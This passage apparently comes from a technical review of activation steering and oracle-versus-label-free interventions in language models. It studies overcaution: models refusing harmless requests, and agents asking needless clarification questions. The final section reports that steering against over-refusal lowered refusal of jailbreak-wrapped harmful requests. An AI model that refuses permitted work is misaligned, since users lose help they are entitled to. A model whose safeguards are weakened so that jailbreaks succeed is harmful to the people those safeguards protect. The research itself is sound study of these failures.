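| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Toward the original letters | Toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
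| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The effect on the original letters stayed large under every relabelling, while the effect on the intended meaning mostly vanished or reversed. An evaluation with only the original labels would have shown a gain of 4.63 without revealing this difference.

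In the prompts used to build the vectors, C was also always the third option. Gao and colleagues separated the letter from its position by shuffling the rows and replacing the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect was tied more closely to the letter than to the row. It carried over from C to Z and to 3, but was weaker there. The effect was also tied more closely to the letter than to the meaning in every model except Qwen, where it was tied more closely to the meaning.

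The source of the activations explains much of the result. Gao and colleagues had recorded the activations just before the answer, after the model had read the list of options. When they recorded them at the end of the situation, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98 per cent. They also identified the few directions that most affect the scores of the letters. Only 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length lay along these directions, but that part alone produced 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. To a large extent, then, the vector acted like the output row $W_c$ in the addition experiment.

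As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues built a vector under each of the six labellings and averaged them. The gain fell from 4.62 to 1.26 under the original labels but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to answer with the words themselves. In three of the four models, the averaged vector favoured the meaning over the letter.

The letter effect also appeared on average in MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, although in Qwen the effect again favoured the meaning. In Social Chemistry 101, where the model classifies actions as bad, OK or good, the average effect instead favoured the meaning under all five relabellings. Gao and colleagues used different layers and strengths for that dataset, so the difference may not be due to the task.

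Shih and colleagues found something similar with function vectors. When they switched which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer, the unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not.

Yes/no questions allow a simpler version of the test. In earlier studies of whether models can detect changes to their own activations, researchers injected a concept's vector and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a control that uses the same injection but asks questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The injection made the model lean toward yes on those questions too, by enough to explain the whole increase in reported detections, so the reports were no evidence that the model had noticed the concept.

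### Knowing which way to push

Passing one of these tests strengthens a claim about mechanism by ruling out a rival explanation, but a user still has to choose the intervention for a new question.

The register edit requires knowing both the current state and the state that should replace it. Shih and colleagues supplied the correct states up to the point of the edit. When they let the model write its own states, they kept only the runs that were correct up to that point, 46 per cent in $Q_8$ and 77 per cent in $D_8$. Anyone using the edit to repair a mistake would need to know the correct state, and could then correct the written text instead.

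A CAA vector can be applied without knowing the answer to each question, as in Raj's test, where the settings were fixed beforehand. Pushing every answer in the same direction may be what the user wants for a goal such as less sycophancy. It usually doesn't suit accuracy, because the right direction depends on the question. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer, so a vector that pushes toward "expected" helps with the chef and hurts with the engineer. Gao and colleagues also checked whether steering made the model better at ranking such pairs. With the original answer letters, the share of pairs in the right order was 1.5 percentage points lower than with random vectors, and none of the other three answer formats showed an improvement.

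Luo and colleagues found the same difficulty with the vector for contradicting mistaken users. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who was wrong and one from a user who was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each, and in all four cases steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three cases it also lowered that score too far when the user was right, as it would if the vector made the model disagree with everyone. In the fourth, the score did not fall too far, but accuracy with mistaken users fell from 79.7 to 78.1 per cent. Avoiding the harm would require a gate that uses the correct answer or a prediction of it.

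Multiple-choice results may also fail to carry over to ordinary writing. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama 2 models and found that the refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice scores but no clear effect on written replies. The sycophancy vector showed the opposite pattern. In Raj's written tests, steering for and against hallucination both raised the average hallucination score slightly. Settings that had passed Raj's limits on lost accuracy still lowered school mathematics scores by 10 points on average.

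Luo and colleagues report the most encouraging result for written replies. Human raters judged answers about the same 64 facts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering raised the share of answers that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, and did not lower it when the user was right. In Qwen3-14B, where the multiple-choice scores had looked better, the gain was under 2 points.

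## Replacing the correct answer with a prediction

When the right push depends on the correct answer, a user who doesn't have the answer can try to predict it. The most direct way to test this is to run an oracle and its label-free replacement on the same inputs. Nelwan and Wicaksono did this for a simple kind of steering, with a control that identifies which part of the prediction matters.

Nelwan and Wicaksono use statements about personality traits as test inputs, and the model accepts or rejects each one with yes or no. The gold label is the answer that someone with the trait would give. For the Christianity trait, the label is yes for "Jesus Christ is my lord and savior" and no for "Christianity is ridiculous". The main study covers six traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. Each of a model's 32 layers has its own CAA vector for each trait. They set the steering strengths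 in advance and vary only which layers they steer.

Using the gold label to choose which layers to steer can amount to choosing the answer. For example, the gold answer for the statement "I do not believe in God or follow the tenets of any religion" is no. Llama gave that answer a probability of 15 per cent before steering. Steering at layers 13, 14 and 15 lowered the probability to 12 per cent, while steering at layers 11, 12 and 13 raised it to 73 per cent.

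### From exhaustive search to a gate

Of the two oracles mentioned earlier, the exhaustive one tries all 4,960 sets of three layers on each input. The greedy one steers one layer $l$ at a time and records its effect,

$$m_l(x) = p_l(y \mid x) - p_0(y \mid x),$$

where $p_0$ is the unsteered probability and $p_l$ the probability after steering layer $l$. It then steers the three layers with the largest effects together. This takes 32 trial runs per input instead of 4,960, and over the full test set it cost at most about 2.6 percentage points of lift for any trait. One likely reason is that the vectors in the most effective middle layers point in similar directions, so many sets of layers are nearly interchangeable.

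The label-free replacement is a ranker that predicts the single-layer effects from the prompt. A separate embedding model converts the prompt into 1,024 numbers, which a standard compression method reduces to 25, and a small neural network $f$ turns those into a score for each layer. For each trait, Nelwan and Wicaksono trained the network on 200 labelled examples to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(m(x)) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big),$$

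which makes it reproduce the relative sizes of the effects. On a new input the ranker reads only the prompt.

A second predictor, the direction classifier, uses the same 25 numbers to predict the gold answer. A gate then uses this prediction to set how many layers to steer. It tries the ranker's top-ranked layer, then the top two, and so on, measuring each time how much the probability of the predicted answer rises. It stops when another layer adds less than 0.1 percentage points or when the model starts to lose the yes/no format, and it keeps the number of layers that worked best. The limit is five layers, or three if the unsteered model favours the other answer. A wrong prediction makes the gate favour changes towards the wrong answer, though it doesn't reverse the steering vectors.

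### Recovery and the control that explains it

Recovery is the lift of the label-free method divided by the lift of the oracle on the same inputs:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean lift of the label-free method}}{\text{mean lift of the oracle}}.$$

With three layers at full strength, the ranker recovered 93 per cent of the exhaustive oracle's lift on Llama (95 per cent interval 90 to 96) and 66 per cent on Aya (51 to 78). Each figure is the average of the six traits' ratios, calculated only on "movable" inputs, meaning those with room for improvement.

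The figures suggest that the ranker has learned which layers suit each input. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this with a much simpler method. For each trait, they used the training inputs to find one fixed set of layers for inputs whose gold answer is yes and another for those whose gold answer is no. The direction classifier then chose between the two sets for each test input. The table compares this method with the others by lift in percentage points, averaged over the six traits.

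| Method, steering three layers | Reads test labels | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set, chosen on training inputs | No | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| One fixed set, chosen on test inputs | Yes | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| Ranker | No | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by predicted answer | No | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Greedy oracle | Yes, for each input | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Exhaustive oracle | Yes, for each input | 32.5 | 21.7 |

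The two fixed sets recover 93 per cent on Llama and 95 per cent on Aya, averaged in the same way as the ranker's recovery. Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated the comparison at a reduced steering strength, giving 12 combinations of trait and strength per model. The ranker beat the two fixed sets in only four combinations on Llama and none on Aya. When both methods used the gate, the two fixed sets matched or beat the ranker in 19 of the 24 combinations. Predicting the answer therefore provides much of the gain, but predicting a separate ranking for every input adds little.

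A single fixed set, which uses no information about the input, already produces most of the lift, and recovery includes that lift in the ranker's score. On Llama, the exhaustive oracle beats the fixed set by 7.1 points, and the ranker gains 4.9 of those points. On Aya, the ranker does slightly worse than the fixed set, but slightly better when the results at reduced strength are included (13.8 points against 13.4).

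Finding the two fixed sets took 992,000 trial runs for each combination, a figure the table omits. That is 155 times as many as the ranker needed for training. When Nelwan and Wicaksono limited both methods to the number of runs used to train the ranker, the two fixed sets still won in all 12 combinations on Aya but lost in eight of the 12 on Llama. The ranker is therefore useful on Llama when trial runs are scarce.

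Nelwan and Wicaksono also argue that different inputs are best steered at different layers. They steered each input with the layers the oracle had chosen for another input with the same gold answer, and on average these did worse than the input's own layers in all twelve cases. This was almost certain to happen, because the oracle picks the best set for each input and a borrowed set cannot beat it. The size of the difference is more informative. By their reported figures, borrowed layers kept about 89 per cent of the lift on Llama and 66 per cent on Aya. For one Llama trait, the lift was 30 points with layers borrowed from inputs with the same answer and 13 points with layers from inputs with the opposite answer.

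### The cost of choosing on the test inputs

The first two rows of the table show how much a score rises when the experimenter uses the test inputs to choose a single setting. The average gain is under one point in both models. In six of the twelve cases, choosing the setting with or without the test inputs gave the same lift to one decimal place. The largest difference, 3.8 points, was for a trait with only eight movable inputs in Aya.

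This is a small gain for a choice among 4,960 options, probably because many of the sets have similar effects. Using the labels separately for each input has a much larger effect, raising the lift above that of the best fixed set by 6.6 points on Llama and 5.1 on Aya. A paper that reports only "oracle layer selection" could mean either procedure, and readers need to know which one it used.

### What the recovery figure leaves out

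Recovery depends on which oracle is in the denominator. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested a fixed set of the three layers with the largest average effects on the test inputs. The ranker matched or beat that set on all six Llama traits, so a paper using it as the oracle would report a recovery of 100 per cent or more. Recovery is also unstable when the oracle's own lift is small or comes from few inputs. For Aya's cognitive enhancement trait, the ranker gained 2.7 points out of a possible 10.9 on 17 inputs, and that trait alone noticeably lowers the average. The confidence interval accounts for the choice of inputs within these six traits, but not for the choice of traits.

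The movable inputs, which a user could not identify without the gold labels, make up 58 per cent of the test inputs for Llama and only 20 per cent for Aya. Moving the cutoff from 0.99 to other values between 0.95 and 0.999 changed recovery by less than three points, but any such cutoff hides damage to inputs the model already answered correctly with near certainty. The fixed set of the three individually strongest layers raised the gold answer's probability by 23.8 points on Llama's 47 movable inputs about consciousness. Over all 100 inputs, the probability fell by 8.1 points, so the other 53 must have lost about 36 points on average.

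The ranker avoided this damage. Across all inputs, it raised the average probability of the gold answer from 77.6 to 94.2 per cent on Llama and from 86.8 to 90.0 per cent on Aya. Aya's gain is much smaller here than on the movable inputs because the model already assigned most gold answers a probability close to 100 per cent.

The gate's main purpose is to avoid damage to the model's writing, and it matters less for the size of the gain. It used fewer layers on average and changed recovery to 92 per cent on Llama and 75 per cent on Aya. Almost all the severe damage occurred in one case, Llama with the trait about creating allies. There the gate cut the average rise in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model, from 45 points to 20, but it also reduced the lift from 15.9 points to 10.6.

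The direction classifier's prediction matched the gold label in 96.6 per cent of test evaluations. If a user wanted only the yes-or-no answer, returning this prediction directly would be simpler than steering, as it was with the probe in the audio experiment. Steering is therefore useful here only if it changes something besides that answer.

The evidence for such a change is limited. Nelwan and Wicaksono asked another language model to judge whether the explanations that followed the answers endorsed the trait. The share judged to endorse it rose from 47.5 to 64.0 per cent on Llama and from 34.4 to 44.9 per cent on Aya, but no human raters checked these judgements. In the example about God, the steered Llama gave the intended answer and then wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal beliefs. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore limit their claim to agreement with the target answer and do not extend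 it to general behaviour.

The correct answer is also unusually easy to predict in this task, because the wording of a statement nearly always reveals which answer fits the trait. A simple classifier can learn the pattern from 200 examples. For a factual question, predicting the correct answer can be as hard as answering the question.

### Ratios of success rates

Oracle gaps also appear in robot control, where the label is whether the robot completed its task. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steered models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They recorded activations from successful and failed attempts and built a filter from each group. If $R$ is the covariance matrix of a group's activations, its filter is

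$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}.$$

This matrix, called a conceptor, keeps the directions in which the activations vary a lot and suppresses the others. The aperture $\alpha$ sets how strict it is. Miao and colleagues combined the two filters into one, $C_{\text{steer}}$, that keeps directions prominent in successes but not in failures. While the robot moves, the method replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

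$$h' = \big((1-\beta)I + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\big)\,h,$$

where $\beta$ is the steering strength.

Testing every combination of layer, aperture and strength on a robot would take many trials, so Miao and colleagues use a rule to narrow the search. It chooses the layer using a summary of each layer's conceptor and limits the range of apertures based on how much the success and failure filters overlap. The rule reached 93 per cent of the best performance found in the full search while testing at most 8 per cent of the combinations.

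This 93 per cent is a ratio of success rates, whereas the 93 per cent on Llama is a ratio of lifts, so the two are not comparable. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts without steering and 70 per cent with the best setting. A rule that reaches 65 per cent has 93 per cent of the oracle's success rate but only 75 per cent of its lift. Even without steering, the robot would have 71 per cent of the oracle's success rate, despite having zero lift.

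The rule replaces most of the search, but building the filters still requires labelled attempts for each task. Miao and colleagues used 15 attempts to fit the filters and choose the settings, then tested on 30 others with new arrangements of the scene. The result is therefore deployable for a task that someone has already recorded. However, Miao and colleagues partly chose how much room there was for improvement. Fully trained models rarely failed on two of the three simulated benchmarks, so they used versions from earlier in training.

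### An oracle for each example as a yardstick

A study can also use an oracle to put small effects on a meaningful scale. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a small number of active features. Among other things, they tested whether the learned features make good steering directions. For each example, an oracle computed the change to the activation that most raised the probability of a target label without exceeding a limit on how far the model's output distribution could move. The model's final layer is linear, so this change can be calculated from the weights and the current activation once the target is known.

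On 360 test examples of emotion classification, steering with learned features beat the strongest control by 7.7 per cent of the oracle's gain (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 11.2). The controls included random directions that had gone through the same selection as the learned ones, so selection cannot explain the difference. The advantage was statistically clear but a small part of what was possible. The 7.7 per cent is the difference between the two methods as a share of the oracle's gain, so it does not show how much of that gain either method recovered.

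Xiao and Wilson also report less favourable tests. In a card game, the selected features had a smaller effect than the strongest random control. Two experiments on generating text with a chosen sentiment missed the success criteria that Xiao and Wilson had set in advance, and the intervals for the features' advantage over random directions included zero. The positive result therefore supports these features for one classification task but is weak evidence that they would steer other outputs.

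### A gate that needs only one prediction

When every failure calls for the same correction, there is no need to predict the answer, only to recognise the failures. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask for clarification when the request is already clear. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam. The workspace contains only one such draft, but the agent asks which one the user means. The correction is always to act instead of asking.

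Asking a question is still right when the request is ambiguous, so the gate has to distinguish ambiguous requests from clear ones. Zavattari and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the request is ambiguous and another to predict whether the model is about to ask a question. The gate fires only when the probes predict that the request is clear and that the model is about to ask. It then changes the activation once, at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its reply. The training labels came from a rule that had access to the correct item in each case, but the gate doesn't need labels when it runs.

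In three runs of 200 new scenarios each, the gate reduced Qwen2.5-3B's total failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. It also caused some harm, because the model asked two to four fewer legitimate questions per run, out of about 93. In every run, adding an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions did worse than leaving the prompt unchanged, which rules out the simplest alternative to the gate.

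Zavattari and colleagues compared the steering direction from the second probe with a "style" direction, the difference between activations when the model was told always to ask and when it was told never to ask. The style direction had little effect in Qwen, but in Gemma 2-2B it reduced a combined measure of monitoring and correction effort by 89 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the probe's direction. Because both directions used the same gate, the gate determined which cases changed, while the best direction depended on the model. Zavattari and colleagues recommend putting effort into the gate and trying several directions.

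The test conditions favour a gate. Before the intervention, Qwen asked an unnecessary question on 84 per cent of clear requests, so there were many failures to correct and few correct actions to spoil. The earlier gating arithmetic implies that the same gate would help less with a model that rarely fails. The scenarios were also short and built in matched pairs, with the same instruction but different items in the workspace. Of thirteen model families screened, only five both asked unnecessary questions and sometimes acted directly. The method needs examples of both behaviours for training, and Zavattari and colleagues tested the gate on two of the five families.

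### When a predictor cannot copy the oracle

Sometimes the information available at deployment doesn't determine what the oracle would do. Suppose one intervention makes a model answer yes, another makes it answer no, and yes has a 70 per cent chance of being right given everything visible in the input. An oracle scores 100 per cent, while the best label-free rule always chooses yes and scores 70 per cent. More training data wouldn't raise that score.

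In the notation used earlier, the best possible label-free method scores

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a \in A}\, \mathbb{E}\big[s(a;x,y) \mid x\big]\Big],$$

while the oracle scores

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a \in A}\, s(a;x,y)\Big].$$

The label-free rule must choose without access to $y$, so it can only maximize the average score over the possible answers. No predictor can close the gap between that maximum and the oracle's score, so recovery stays below 100 per cent whenever the gap is positive.

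Measurements of such a limit come from another field, feature acquisition, the study of what information to collect before making a prediction. In medicine, for example, a system might choose which test to order next. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built an oracle that is given the patient's diagnosis and the results of tests not yet ordered. It chooses the test whose result would most reduce the error of a fixed diagnostic model. They then trained a student model to copy these choices using only the results already available.

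Patients with the same visible results may need different tests, so no student can copy every choice. If $a^*$ is the oracle's choice, the highest possible rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a P(a^* = a \mid x)\Big].$$

Meng and colleagues call this recoverability. Unlike recovery, which compares scores, it counts matching choices. They estimated it by grouping cases with similar visible results and measuring how often the oracle made its most common choice within each group. The estimates ranged from 0.30 to 0.53 across six datasets, only some of which were medical.

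The low end of this range may be close to chance, because the most common choice in a small group is frequent partly by luck. If ten patients each received one of eleven tests at random, the most common test would account for about 26 per cent of them on average. Meng and colleagues instead compare the estimates with the 9 per cent rate for a random guess among eleven options. Grouping similar patients can also hide information that a better model would use, which would make the estimate too low.

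Low agreement doesn't always mean a low score, because another choice may be nearly as good. The greedy and exhaustive oracles of Nelwan and Wicaksono often chose different layers, yet their lifts were close. The gap was larger in feature acquisition, where the student's choices gave an accuracy of 82.3 per cent on a brain tumour dataset, against 95.4 for the oracle's, and 67.8 against 99.0 on an artificial dataset. Some of the oracle's lead comes from selection, since an oracle with access to the diagnosis can pick a test whose result happens to favour the correct answer.

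Meng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to missing information. Making the students larger or changing their design raised average accuracy by at most about half a point. Meng and colleagues also trained students with a different oracle that saw the test results but not the diagnosis. These students were only about one point less accurate, so most of the useful guidance did not depend on knowing the diagnosis.

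When a language model is given an arithmetic or logic question, the prompt fully determines the answer. If each question also has a single best intervention, recoverability under the formula is 1. A small predictor can still fail because finding that intervention requires solving the problem. This may be why Mehrafarin and Konstas's regressor brought no gain.

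## When a readable signal fails to correct the model

Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is often easier than predicting the correct answer. If the activations of successful and unsuccessful runs differ in a consistent direction, a user could push every run toward the successful side without knowing any answers. In the addition experiment, pushing runs this way flipped fewer than a tenth of the answers, even though the probe was perfect. Later studies have tried more directions, more positions in the text and other kinds of task.

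### Correctness directions in ChainSearch

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with only 3 million parameters to play a version of the numbers round from the television game Countdown. The player must combine some of six given numbers to make a target between 100 and 999. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model might multiply 6 by 75, fail to reach 425 from 450, and go back. It could then multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. The model writes out every step, including the steps back, and ends with an expression for the target. They call this task ChainSearch, and a program can check after each step whether the target can still be reached. The model's final expression was right on 71 per cent of test problems.

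Early in the solution, linear probes already predicted well above chance whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The probes were therefore most accurate when the model had almost finished and had little left to correct.

Nwadike and colleagues built steering directions from the probe's weights, from the difference between average activations on right and wrong solutions, and by training a vector to make a valid final expression more probable while the model stayed frozen. They built all the directions on training problems, chose settings on validation problems, and ran the model with and without steering on the same held-out problems. No target number appeared in both training and test data, because problems with the same target often have nearly identical solutions.

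The directions looked most consistent in the attention heads, so Nwadike and colleagues steered there first, on 256 test problems per setting. At its usual accuracy, the model would get about 74 of these wrong without steering. At best, the mean difference repaired 5 answers and broke 4, and the trained vector repaired 5 and broke 3. Steering all 22 heads with the probe's weights repaired 3 and broke 7. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. Neither sign of the mean-difference direction was consistently better, and choosing the heads that best separated right from wrong solutions did not consistently beat choosing heads at random.

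These tests could have missed a small benefit. Five repairs and three breakages are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 3. The search for a good steering strength was also coarse, since it scored each setting on only 16 validation problems. The model answered perhaps five of those incorrectly, too few to recognise a setting that repairs one wrong answer in ten. A large benefit would still have been hard to miss, because the held-out tests covered 236 settings.

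Nwadike and colleagues suggest that correctness may have a non-linear structure that a single direction cannot capture. A simpler possibility is that, as in the addition experiment, one fixed vector cannot specify a different move for each problem. The trained vector was also optimized only to make the right expression more probable after steps the model had already written. In the test, the model wrote new steps, which the vector had not been trained to improve.

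### Seven directions in a looped model

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made a similar attempt with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The main task was a set of logic puzzles. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's own token probabilities.

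Part of this signal may reflect the difficulty of the question. On a second, harder set of puzzles, a baseline that combined token probabilities with facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, predicted success about as well as the activations did (0.681 against 0.683). One of those facts was the correct option, which a user would not know. But difficulty does not explain the whole signal, because given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the visible text also contained much of the information.

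Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction. Four were calculations: the weights of a probe, a rescaled version of those weights, the gradient of a probe's score, and the difference between average activations on successful and unsuccessful answers. The other three were adapters, small networks that produce the steering vector. Kirin derived one from a classifier, trained one to raise the correct answer's score, and trained the last by reinforcement learning. None of the seven consistently raised success on held-out questions. The adapter trained on the correct answer's score raised that score on prepared text but not on text the model wrote itself. The trained vector in ChainSearch failed in a similar way. The reinforcement-learning adapter did best, with a success rate equivalent to 23 right answers out of 48, compared with 22 for a random direction and 21 for the unsteered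 model.

This is weaker evidence against steering than the number of methods suggests. Most of the tests used 6 to 12 tasks, and the pushes were small. The directions also came from older probes, and Kirin never steered with the probe that had read the first 48 tokens. Kirin therefore limits the conclusion to the methods, strengths and sample sizes tried.

The activations were more useful for deciding which answers to trust. When the model gave only the 70 per cent of answers that a probe ranked highest, 92.6 per cent were right, compared with 88.4 per cent when the ranking used length and token probabilities. This probe read everything up to the final answer line, by which point the model had often stated its conclusion. A rule based on length and format did as well as a probe at choosing the best of four finished answers, picking a right one for 35 of 39 questions against the probe's 34.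 Both uses require only ranking answers, not knowing how to correct a wrong one.

### Why separating right from wrong is not enough

A two-dimensional example shows how a perfect probe can be useless for steering. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $p$ and $q$. The number $p$ reflects how easy the question is, and no later layer uses it. The number $q$ determines the answer, which is right when $q$ is positive. The average activation is $(3, 1)$ when the model is right and $(-3, -1)$ when it is wrong.

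The score that decides the answer is $s(h) = o \cdot h$ with $o = (0, 1)$. Steering by $\alpha v$ changes it to

$$s(h + \alpha v) = s(h) + \alpha\, (o \cdot v).$$

If $p$ is positive for every right answer and negative for every wrong one, the direction $v = (1, 0)$ separates them with an AUROC of 1. But $o \cdot v$ is zero, so no push along $v$, however strong, changes any answer.

The difference between the two averages works better because it includes some of $q$. Scaled to length 1, it is about $(0.95, 0.32)$. Repairing a typical wrong answer takes a push of length 3.2 along this direction, compared with 1 along $q$. If the averages differed ten times as much in $p$, at $(30, 1)$ and $(-30, -1)$, the signal would be easier to read, but the required push would grow to 30. In a real model, a push that large would probably disturb other things.

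Even a direction that affects the answer may not suit every question. If half of the wrong answers need a higher $q$ and the other half a lower one, the average correction is zero. This is the more likely problem in ChainSearch, at least for the trained vector, because Nwadike and colleagues fitted that vector to the model's output, which should have steered it away from directions that don't affect the output.

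Real models are not linear, and neither study establishes why its directions failed. Kirin tested one geometric explanation, that the available pushes could not move the model in the directions that matter for success. The direction separating right from wrong continuations overlapped slightly more with the pushes than a random direction would (0.018 against 0.014), but directions fitted to shuffled labels overlapped even more (0.023). Only 8 of the 344 continuations were right, so the test provides little evidence for or against this explanation.

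Steering can sometimes improve accuracy by changing a model's general behavior instead of targeting correctness directly. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier work in which discouraging excessive reflection produced more correct answers. If a model reflects too much on most questions, applying the same steering to every question can improve its overall accuracy.

### Missed hazards in clinical triage

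A model that encodes medical emergencies internally but omits them from its output would be an obvious candidate for steering. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in 400 cases. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme. Physicians judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard requiring action.

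Qwen 2.5 7B reported 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1 per cent. A probe on its activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and describe a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but the two measures are not on the same scale, since AUROC measures ranking and sensitivity depends on a threshold. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison, with the probe correct on about 96 per cent of the cases and the model's replies correct on 70 per cent.

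The probe may also have succeeded partly by telling the physician's cases from the real messages, which is easier than recognising hazards. Hazards made up 66 per cent of the physician's cases and 6 per cent of the real messages, so a classifier that only recognised which set a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's AUROC was 0.964 at the first layer it was trained on, before the model had done much processing, so differences in wording probably account for a good part of its success.

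Basu and colleagues tried to use the signal to correct two models. Steerling-8B computes part of its output from 33,732 named medical concepts, which an experimenter can turn up or down. They steered Qwen with features from a sparse autoencoder and with the difference between average activations on reported and missed hazards. The table gives their main results, with counts for Steerling-8B covering only the cases written by the physician.

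| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Reported hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, average difference, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, average difference, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

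Steering with concepts corrected 20 per cent of the missed hazards but made the model miss 53 per cent of those it had reported. Random concepts had a similar effect, so there is no evidence that the choice of concepts mattered. These results are for Steerling-8B and don't show how well the signal in Qwen can be used.

Intervening on the autoencoder features changed no classifications at either of the two strengths tested. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Since random features had no effect either, the intervention may have been too weak, or a fault may have kept it from reaching the output.

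The best result in Qwen came from a strong push, which corrected 19 missed hazards but lost 4 that the model had reported. This would raise sensitivity from 45 to 56 per cent. Random directions probably would not do as well, since at strength 5 one random direction corrected 3 hazards and lost 9, while the real direction had a net gain of 10. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before making this comparison at strength 10.

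These experiments were not a clean test of a deployable method. Basu and colleagues used each case's hazard category to choose its concepts, although they left the case itself out of the averages. They built the direction in Qwen from the same cases they tested it on, and the strength of 10 was the best of the five they tried. These choices should all have helped the interventions, so the low correction rates are still informative. The net gain of 15 hazards is less informative because it might shrink on new cases.

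The count of corrections covers only hazards, so a vector that made Qwen recommend a doctor to everyone would correct every miss without losing any hazard Qwen had already caught. The effect on the 256 harmless cases matters just as much. Basu and colleagues also identified detected hazards by searching the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed replies that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised Qwen's original sensitivity to 72.9 per cent, so Qwen had already caught about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered replies equally. But they derived the steering direction by comparing replies that the search counted as detections with replies that it didn't, so steering may partly have changed how Qwen addressed the reader.

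Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to a person. It would do much better on these cases than any of the steered models, if it works on messages from a single source.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives a more favourable medical result, though most erroneous answers still did not become safe. Its monitor reads a model's activations while the model writes and opens a correction window when it detects a risk. In paired runs, this turned 12.6 per cent of erroneous answers into safe ones and made 1.8 per cent of safe answers worse. By the earlier arithmetic for gates, it helps more answers than it harms when more than about 13 per cent of answers are erroneous. Timing probably helps, since the window opened no later than the point where the error could be confirmed in 55 per cent of the risky answers.

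### Steering refusal and its side effects

Steering has worked better for behaviours that call for the same change on many inputs, and refusal is the clearest example. Models trained for safety sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to reduce this over-refusal in four models with five steering methods. They built each steering vector from 256 training examples, chose its strength on 100 others, and then applied it to new requests without using any labels.

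Most of the methods worked, but a vector trained directly on good replies gave smaller or inconsistent gains. The steered models still usually refused ordinary harmful requests and mostly kept their general knowledge and arithmetic ability. Goyal and Daumé then combined 25 jailbreaks, texts written to get around a model's safeguards, with 100 harmful requests, placing the jailbreak before the request. The table shows the results for partial orthogonalization, a method designed to protect refusal by removing from the vector any part along the direction for genuine refusals. Each cell gives the percentage before and after steering.

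| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe on harmful requests | Safe with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 100 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 → 87 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 → 92 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 → 55 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The first two columns show a success, and someone who evaluated only those results would have recommended the method. The last column shows that it lowered safety under jailbreaks in all four models. The other four methods also lowered it in every model, by 5 to 30 points.

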